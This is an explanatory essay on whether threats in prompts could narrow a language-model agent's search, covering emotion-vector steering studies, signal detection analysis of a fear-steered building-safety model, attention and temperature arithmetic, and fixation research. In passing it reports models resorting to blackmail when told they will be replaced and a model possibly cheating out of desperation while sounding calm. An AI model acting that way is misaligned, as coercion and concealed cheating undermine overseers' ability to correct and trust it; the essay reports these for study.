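| Part of fear | Replanning | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | 46.0% less often at +3 | 16.7% more at +3 |
| Low valence | More often | 16.0% more at −3 |
| Low dominance | More often | Probably fewer, as the agent did best at +3 (28.0% more) |

A frightened agent might therefore replan less, more or about as often as a neutral one, depending on which part is strongest. Mild alarm and panic could also have different effects, because replanning was least frequent at an arousal of +3 and became more frequent again above that.

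Adding up the three effects would not settle the question. Sun and colleagues report each dimension separately and acknowledge that the three are not fully independent, so steering towards high arousal may also have changed valence. They tested a small model in a basic agent and did not give the agent a threatening prompt. Replanning also does not measure breadth, because an agent that never changes its plan may have planned to read ten files from the start.

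### Fear and the threshold for an alarm

Zhou's experiment tests what a model reports once it has the evidence. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looked at photographs of buildings after an earthquake and marked each building green, yellow or red, with red meaning unsafe. Of the 65 buildings in the test set, 37 were unsafe. The model marked only 10 of those red (27.0%), and none of the other 28.

Zhou found a direction for fear by comparing the model's activations for frightening photographs with those for neutral ones. Screening had removed pictures of damaged buildings and disasters, so the direction should not simply represent destruction. With a moderate amount of the fear direction added, the model marked 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings red (75.7%), but also 10 of the 28 other buildings.

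Signal detection theory, a standard way to study decisions about uncertain evidence, separates two possible reasons for such a change. The model might have become better at telling unsafe buildings from the rest, or it might have needed less evidence before it raised the alarm. The first is its sensitivity, d′, and the second its decision criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe buildings marked red, and F is the share of other buildings wrongly marked red. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups better. A higher c means it needs more evidence before it marks a building red.

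A share of zero would make z infinite, so Zhou added 0.5 to each count of red marks and 1 to each total. Without steering, H was then 10.5/38, or 0.276, and F was 0.5/29, or 0.017. Their z values are −0.59 and −2.11, so d′ = −0.59 + 2.11 = 1.52 and c = ½ × (0.59 + 2.11) = 1.35.

| Measure | No steering | Fear added |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings marked red | 10 of 37 | 28 of 37 |
| Other buildings marked red | 0 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
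| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.52 | 1.03 |
| Decision criterion (c) | 1.35 | −0.16 |

Adding the fear direction therefore made the model much more likely to raise an alarm but no better at recognising danger. The fall in sensitivity may have little to do with fear, because adding a random direction of the same size reduced sensitivity slightly more. But the random direction and a direction for happiness both barely changed the number of unsafe buildings the model found. When Zhou subtracted the fear direction, the model marked no buildings red.

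The model first wrote a description of the photographs, then chose a colour using that description, similar past cases and safety rules. Adding fear only in the description stage produced 94.4% of the increase in unsafe buildings found, so fear must have changed what the model reported seeing. It did not simply make the descriptions more alarming, since the rated damage went up for 21 buildings and down for 15.

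Zhou's result can't show whether fear narrows a search, because the model received all the photographs of a building and couldn't choose to look at fewer. If a debugging agent reacted the same way, it would report more hidden issues from the same files, and more of its reports would be wrong.

The experiment covers one model and 65 buildings. Zhou could not find a usable direction for sadness, so the effect may come from unpleasant emotion in general. Arousal is an unlikely explanation, because people had rated the frightening photographs as slightly less arousing than the sad ones. The fear direction might also represent danger in the scene more than anything like being afraid, and it would be no surprise if that made a model more likely to call a building unsafe.

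### Fear in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and values the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic writes that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse because "fear distorts judgment". The company wants Claude to act from security and curiosity, and to feel settled enough to express uncertainty, ask what a user means or object when something seems wrong. Anthropic argues that pressure has less effect on a mind that does not feel threatened.

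This is a design goal supported by an analogy with people, not a claim that fear narrows a search. Anthropic's own evidence is more mixed than the constitution suggests, because paranoia made Mythos Preview more careful. Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution not to hide any negative states it may have, which is a sensible precaution if a model can cheat out of something like desperation while sounding calm.

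If the training works, newer Claude models may react less to threats than other companies' models do, and we would learn little about those models from testing Claude alone. The training can't explain WUJI's results, however, because WUJI used Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which the constitution formed a large part of training.

### Is this enough to count as fear?

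Goldenberg and Gross, two psychologists, think Anthropic's term "functional emotions" goes too far. Their objection concerns what emotions do, rather than a model's lack of a body or conscious feelings. In their view, an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a person thinks and acts in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions until the danger has passed.

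They accept that Claude does some of the first job. But they point out that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a single, stable vector for fear looks to them more like a learned concept of fear than fear itself. They conclude that Claude does not do the second job at all. The network runs the same sequence of calculations for every token, and an active emotion vector affects the output the same way as any other feature of the text.

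If they are right, a model has no equivalent of the narrowing that threat-rigidity theory depends on. But they infer this from how the network is built and did not test it. Steering Mythos Preview changed how much it deliberated before acting, which is arguably a change in how it works as well as in what it writes. An agent's search also takes many steps, so the agent could open fewer and fewer files even if the network ran identical calculations at each step.

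Goldenberg and Gross argue that a frightened crowd has a real collective emotion, although no single body contains it, because the whole group's attention narrows towards the threat. By the same reasoning, narrowing in an agent would count as something like fear even if it appeared only in the sequence of its actions. A researcher could look for it by steering a debugging agent towards "afraid" and checking whether it opens fewer files.

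## At which steps does the human mechanism fail to carry over?

If rigidity requires arousal and language models have no arousal, then threats cannot make them rigid, and there is no need for an experiment that counts the files a threatened agent opens. WUJI came close to this argument when it explained the lack of a clear effect by saying that a model has no career to protect.

"Arousal" can mean a bodily state or any state that plays a similar role, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both premises true.

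### Does rigidity require arousal?

Calm people can be rigid too. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes two forms of fixation, in which experience keeps people from seeing new solutions. In functional fixedness, a person can't see a new use for a familiar thing. In a mental set, a person doesn't look for another method because one worked before.

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated mental sets in 1942 with problems about water jars. In one problem, people had jars that held 21, 127 and 3 units and needed to measure 100. They could fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with the same solution, they had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and needed 20. Many used the long method again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), although 23 − 3 would have been enough. Practice alone could produce this habit, without any threat.

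Similarly, experts are prone to fixation because their knowledge leads them straight to familiar solutions. *Innovating with Generative AI* stresses that such experts do not lack effort. A developer who uses threats to make an agent try harder may therefore be addressing the wrong problem.

These findings refute the first premise as stated, but they do not rule out a narrower version, that a *threat* can make someone rigid only by arousing them. Even this does not hold for organisations, because a crisis can overload a company whose staff all stay calm. For individuals it is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Cortisol alone has almost no effect on the mental abilities that stress impairs, and people under stress may stay too long with one option because they are pessimistic about the others.

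The second premise is true of bodily arousal. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* reports on a paper in which Akila Kadambi and colleagues argue that current models have no equivalent of the way people constantly monitor their own fatigue, uncertainty and needs. But then the first premise must also be about bodily arousal, and it is doubtful that this is what narrows people's attention. If arousal means any state that makes a system react more intensely, a model might have such a state. Researchers have found patterns inside models that roughly track emotional intensity, and have made an agent replan less often by steering one of these patterns.

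The argument therefore doesn't settle the question. A threat could fail to affect a model at any of the steps that psychologists describe in people, and some of those steps carry over to models much better than others.

### A threat to something with nothing at stake

In people, the process starts with appraisal, which depends on what they care about. The review *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* defines emotions as responses to things that matter to an individual's "goals, needs and well-being". A model can represent "you will be replaced" as bad news for an AI assistant, but it doesn't follow that the model has a need that replacement would frustrate.

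Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, describes what is missing as "endogenous stakes", meaning that an event matters to a system because the system's own functioning depends on it. In Zare's example, a robot with a flat battery stops whatever anyone writes, but a model can ignore or later contradict a sentence about a flat battery, and a new prompt can override it. By this standard, a threat in a system prompt is only a sentence, and the agent has the same tools, files and number of steps with or without it.

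Agents do face some real limits, however. A model can process only so much text at once, and developers often limit how much an agent may use. *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, an essay by the neuroscientist Nicole Rust in The Transmitter, describes a case in which Claude had used up much of its computing budget. Its "desperate" pattern became active, and its reasoning included the line "I need to be efficient." A shrinking budget is closer to Zare's flat battery than a threat of dismissal is, and it could well shorten a search.

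Even so, the model presumably learned about its budget by reading a number, and a false number might have had the same effect. Zare would accept a system without a physical body, even one built entirely on text, if the system could not ignore the relevant information.

Appraisal must also affect what the model does. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine models how it would feel to win or lose sums between 20p and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount and a 50:50 gamble over the same sums. In choices like these, people usually weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain.

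When the models rated each sum separately, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. Most of this difference disappeared when the models made choices. Their loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means losses and gains count equally. The models' ratings didn't reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did.

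The ratings also depended on how the researchers asked. When two of the models rated many sums in a single prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amount of money. A model's report that a threat feels terrible is therefore weak evidence that the threat will change how it searches.

Models may still react to possible losses. Marks and Vollberg used small, imaginary sums and threatened nobody, and other experiments have found that some models resort to blackmail when they learn they are about to be replaced. But Marks and Vollberg's results give no reason to expect that a threatened loss has the special influence over models that it often has over people.

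### Arousal that depends on the text

Human arousal outlasts its cause. If a manager threatens a programmer and leaves the room, the programmer's heart may still be pounding when she opens the next file. A model has no such state that persists between steps. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as "fundamentally stateless": each call to the model starts afresh, and chat software creates the appearance of continuity by resending the earlier conversation. Agent software does much the same with the record of the agent's work.

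A developer could add a lasting emotional state to an agent. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) compares agents whose software calculated their emotional state from scratch at each turn with agents whose software stored the state and updated it. Only the stored state lagged or recovered gradually after a disturbance.

If the software keeps 80% of the previous value at each step, a shock of 1 falls to 0.8 after one step, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. Without storage, it falls to zero as soon as its cause leaves the text. A threatening sentence in a system prompt doesn't add this storage.

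But the written threat stays in the text, and the model reads it at step 50 just as it did at step 1. In that respect it lasts longer than human arousal, which fades. Its share of the text shrinks quickly, though. A 40-word threat makes up a tenth of a 400-word prompt, but only about a thousandth of the text once the agent has read 40,000 words of code. Its influence may not shrink in proportion, because developers train models to give system prompts special weight.

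Anthropic has some evidence that emotional context carries over into neutral text. In one test, a user told Claude that their marriage had been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The activation of the "happy" vector differed slightly between the two versions while the model read the identical part, and differed much more just before the reply. However, the identical part was only a couple of sentences long, and nobody knows whether a threat would have a similar effect after an agent has read dozens of files.

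A threat can probably change the intensity of emotion that a model represents. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that emotional prompts from earlier research shifted both valence and arousal inside models. The effect of such a shift is much less clear. When Sun and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B to extremely high or low arousal, it finished more answers within the length limit, apparently because it cut its reasoning short. This happened at both extremes, so it may not be rigidity, though it looks similar. The steering also set arousal directly, which a threat in a prompt cannot do.

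### Attention that does not run out

Easterbrook's hypothesis assumes that people can use only some of the information around them. Language models have a mechanism called attention, but it works quite differently from human attention.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which each token gathers information from the tokens before it. Many small components called attention heads do this work. A head turns the current token into a list of numbers called a query, q, and turns each earlier token i into a list of the same length called a key, kᵢ. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the lists' length, d. This gives the earlier token a score, sᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, wᵢ, that add up to 1:

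sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

wᵢ = e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ

The head blends information from the earlier tokens according to these weights. If it gives an error message a score of 2 and an odd value elsewhere in the log a score of 0, the weights are 88% and 12%. If the prompt also contains a threat with a score of 2, the error message and the threat get 47% each and the odd value gets 6%. Within this head, the threat halves the weight of a peripheral cue, which looks a lot like narrowing.

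A large model has many attention heads in each layer, and each head computes its own attention weights. If one head puts most of its weight on the threat, another can still attend to an anomalous value. The model also processes every token it receives, so fear could not use up a fixed supply of effort. Models sometimes fail to use information they have read, but a shift of weight in one head doesn't show that this has happened.

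An attention head can't give weight to a file the agent hasn't opened. The program in WUJI's experiment had 26 source files, so an agent that opened two would know nothing about the contents of the other 24, however evenly it spread its attention over the two it read. If a threat reduces the information an agent takes in, the clearest sign should be in the files it opens and the searches it runs. A researcher who measured only attention weights could miss a very narrow search, or find a strong focus on the threat in an agent that went on to read everything.

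### The dominant response as a sharper choice

In drive theory, more drive widens the gap between the strongest habit and the rest. The nearest counterpart in a model is a sharper distribution of choices. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. The developer can adjust this with a setting called temperature, T:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

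Suppose, as a simplification, that an agent chooses among three whole actions with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three terms are e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first action has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 67%. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, just as doubling the drive doubles the strength of every habit.

| Next action | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
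|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the line that crashed | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| Trace the text back to its source | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| Check other files for the same mistake | 0 | 9% | 2% |

A small change at each step could add up to a large effect over a whole investigation. If the agent makes ten such choices and the scores never change, its chance of checking the other files at least once is 61% at a temperature of 1 and 15% at 0.5. A real agent's scores change as it reads more, so these figures are only an illustration.

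No one has tested whether threats sharpen an agent's choices in this way. A threat can't change the temperature setting, but it could change the scores. It might spread them all further apart, as drive theory would suggest, or raise only one. For example, WUJI's threatening prompt included the words "Passive = fired", which might make an agent more likely to check other files.

Researchers could test this by pausing an agent just after it has read the error message, then sampling its next action a few hundred times with the threat in the prompt and a few hundred times without it. They would need to compare whole actions, because temperature applies to each token and one action may take many tokens. In the nearest existing evidence, an experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose more randomly after writing anxious text than after writing happy text, which gives the idea little support.

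### Models get stuck without a threat

Models can also show something like a mental set when nobody has threatened them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedEinst* with 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first description in each pair was a typical case. The second kept most of the details but changed the key evidence, so that a different disease was the correct diagnosis.

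The "trap rate" in the table is how often a model repeated its first diagnosis in the second case, counting only pairs where the first diagnosis was right.

| Model | First case right | Both cases right | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% |

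GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis in about 28% of all pairs (0.543 × 0.519). In more than 35% of its errors, it ignored the key symptoms completely. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more likely to get stuck because they have learned the usual patterns so well. Their evidence is mixed. GPT-5 and Gemini have high trap rates, but the largest Qwen3 model has a lower rate than the small one, and size made no meaningful difference across all models.

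The trap rate probably overstates fixation. The researchers chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and a model that can't tell the two apart will often give the same answer twice. Newer models have also replaced most of those in the table. Still, many models gave the usual diagnosis even though the case they were given included evidence against it.

*IDEAFix* (2026) found that models also kept returning to familiar solutions when generating ideas. Asking for wild or absurd ideas made the results only moderately more novel. Adding surprising or negative keywords also helped somewhat. This suggests that unpleasant wording doesn't always narrow a model's thinking, although keywords are not threats.

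*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. A model generates each token based on the text so far, so its first idea makes related ideas more likely, much as one association leads to another in people. The framework suggests that giving a model a persona can cause fixation in the same way. If so, casting an agent as a frightened employee might narrow its search simply by giving it a persona, and casting it as a cheerful employee might have the same effect.

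In WUJI's first study, a debugging agent with no special prompt typically read the file named in the task, fixed the most obvious problem and stopped. Threat-rigidity theory predicts this behavior from a threatened agent, but this agent had received no threat. This behavior also makes the effect of a threat harder to detect, because an agent that already reads only one or two files can hardly read fewer.

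### Other ways a threat could narrow a search

A threat could also make an agent search less for reasons that have nothing to do with fear.

A threat could affect an agent through imitation. Anthropic describes how training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, and the training text shows how people usually behave under threat. Some frightened employees in that text do only what their boss asked for, while others work all night, and a model might imitate either. Deaconu and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest when a task leaves the model free to decide how to respond. A debugging agent has much freedom in choosing which files to read, so tests that use exam questions may understate the effect. Researchers could test for imitation by adding to the prompt that the agent is the kind of worker who becomes more thorough when threatened. If imitation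 is the cause, the search should widen.

An agent can also learn from a threat that the developer cares about the result, and often what the developer would count as failure. WUJI's prompt included "Asking = weakness", from which an agent could reasonably conclude that it shouldn't mention its doubts. If failure seems to mean leaving the reported crash unfixed, it makes sense to spend every step on that crash. This would look like rigidity even though the agent was only doing what the developer seemed to want. If this explanation is right, a calm statement of what counts as failure should have the same effect.

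An agent's dominant response could also come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. If success means passing the tests for a reported fault, the agent gains nothing by finding other faults, so it could learn to fix the obvious one and stop.

A threat might then trigger this habit if harsh or demanding prompts often came with such tasks during training. This is speculative, but developers could test it on versions of a model saved at different stages of training. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the threat's effect should grow as training continues.

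Finally, the threat may just be a distraction. Some models have replied to a threatening email instead of answering the exam question that came with it. If distraction is the cause, an equally long and irrelevant passage about something pleasant should do as much harm.

Several of these effects could occur together and cancel out. If an agent opens two fewer files because it is imitating a timid employee and two more because the task seems important, the average number of files opened won't change.

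### Is a represented emotion an emotion?

Some emotion scientists and philosophers would allow that a system without a body or feelings could have emotions. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, treats emotions as functional states, defined by what they do, and leaves conscious experience as a separate question. On this account, emotions usually last longer than a reflex and vary in strength. They combine many kinds of input into one central state, which then affects many kinds of behaviour. Adolphs says one would build these features into an artificial system for the same purpose.

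Rust makes a similar point about memory. People say that a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without assuming that it experiences remembering. Vaidya (2025), in *Can Machines Have Emotions*, argues from the way people regulate their emotions that neither feelings nor bodily reactions are essential to anger. Vaidya thinks anger does require certain judgements, and that a machine with artificial general intelligence could make them and so could have emotions such as anger. Because that claim is about artificial general intelligence, it wouldn't automatically cover every chatbot.

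The best evidence for this side is that emotion vectors affect what a model chooses as well as how it sounds. Anthropic had Claude compare 64 activities and calculated an Elo score for each from its preferences. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, enough for the model to pick it about 77% of the time over one it had previously liked equally. Steering towards "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

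The strongest argument against the human mechanism carrying over starts from the difference between an emotion and the concept of that emotion. Adolphs also insists on this distinction in *How should neuroscience study emotions?* A novelist can understand panic well enough to write about it while feeling calm. Anthropic's vectors come from stories about characters, so they may represent only what the model knows about fear.

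Steering doesn't rule this out because, as Zare points out, a model uses concepts to predict text, so changing a concept will change what the model writes. Zare would want evidence of a state that changes with the system's own history and circumstances, and that human writing about emotion can't fully explain.

Other scientists give the body a larger role. Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist note in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect* that scholars have argued for centuries that affect involves representing the state of one's body. A language model has no body to represent. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a body, but they expect an emotion's effects to last through an episode.

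The case against the human mechanism carrying over to models is stronger for now, mainly because nobody has found a lasting emotional state in a model. But Adolphs would be interested in much the same evidence as Goldenberg and Gross, namely a change that lasts over many steps and affects several kinds of behaviour. An agent that searched more narrowly throughout a task would provide some of that evidence.

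### What a result could show about the cause

If a well-controlled experiment found that threatened agents open fewer files, it would show that threats can narrow an agent's search. But imitation or a habit from training could explain the result as well as fear could. To learn more about the cause, researchers would need to measure the "afraid" vector while the agent works.

| Does the threat raise "afraid"? | Does the search narrow? | What this would suggest |
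|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Something like fear may contribute |
| Yes | No | The model represents the danger, but this doesn't change its search |
| No | Yes | Another cause is more likely, such as a habit or a guess about what the developer wants |
| No | No | The model may not have treated the words as a real danger |

In the first case, researchers could hold the "afraid" vector at its normal level while leaving the threat in the prompt. Suppose agents open ten files without a threat, seven with one, and nine with a threat and the vector held at its normal level. Two-thirds of the threat's effect would then depend on the vector. This result still wouldn't distinguish fear from imitation, because a model might use the same vector to predict how a frightened character would behave.

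Deleting the threat halfway through the task would test whether its effect lasts. A frightened person would stay aroused for a while. An agent has no such state, so any remaining narrowing would have to come from the text it had already produced, such as a short list of suspects written under the threat. That could still be a serious problem for the developer, because removing the threat would not restore the wider search.

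A null result would be harder to interpret. WUJI's experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but even a very large one could find no difference because two effects cancelled out or because the agent already searched narrowly. The model might also have treated the threat as a bluff, in which case the result would be weak evidence of how it would react to a danger it represented as real. A precise null result would still matter to developers, because it would show that the threat had no practical effect on how widely that agent searched in those tasks. It wouldn't prove that the model lacks anything like fear, since the threat may not have triggered it.
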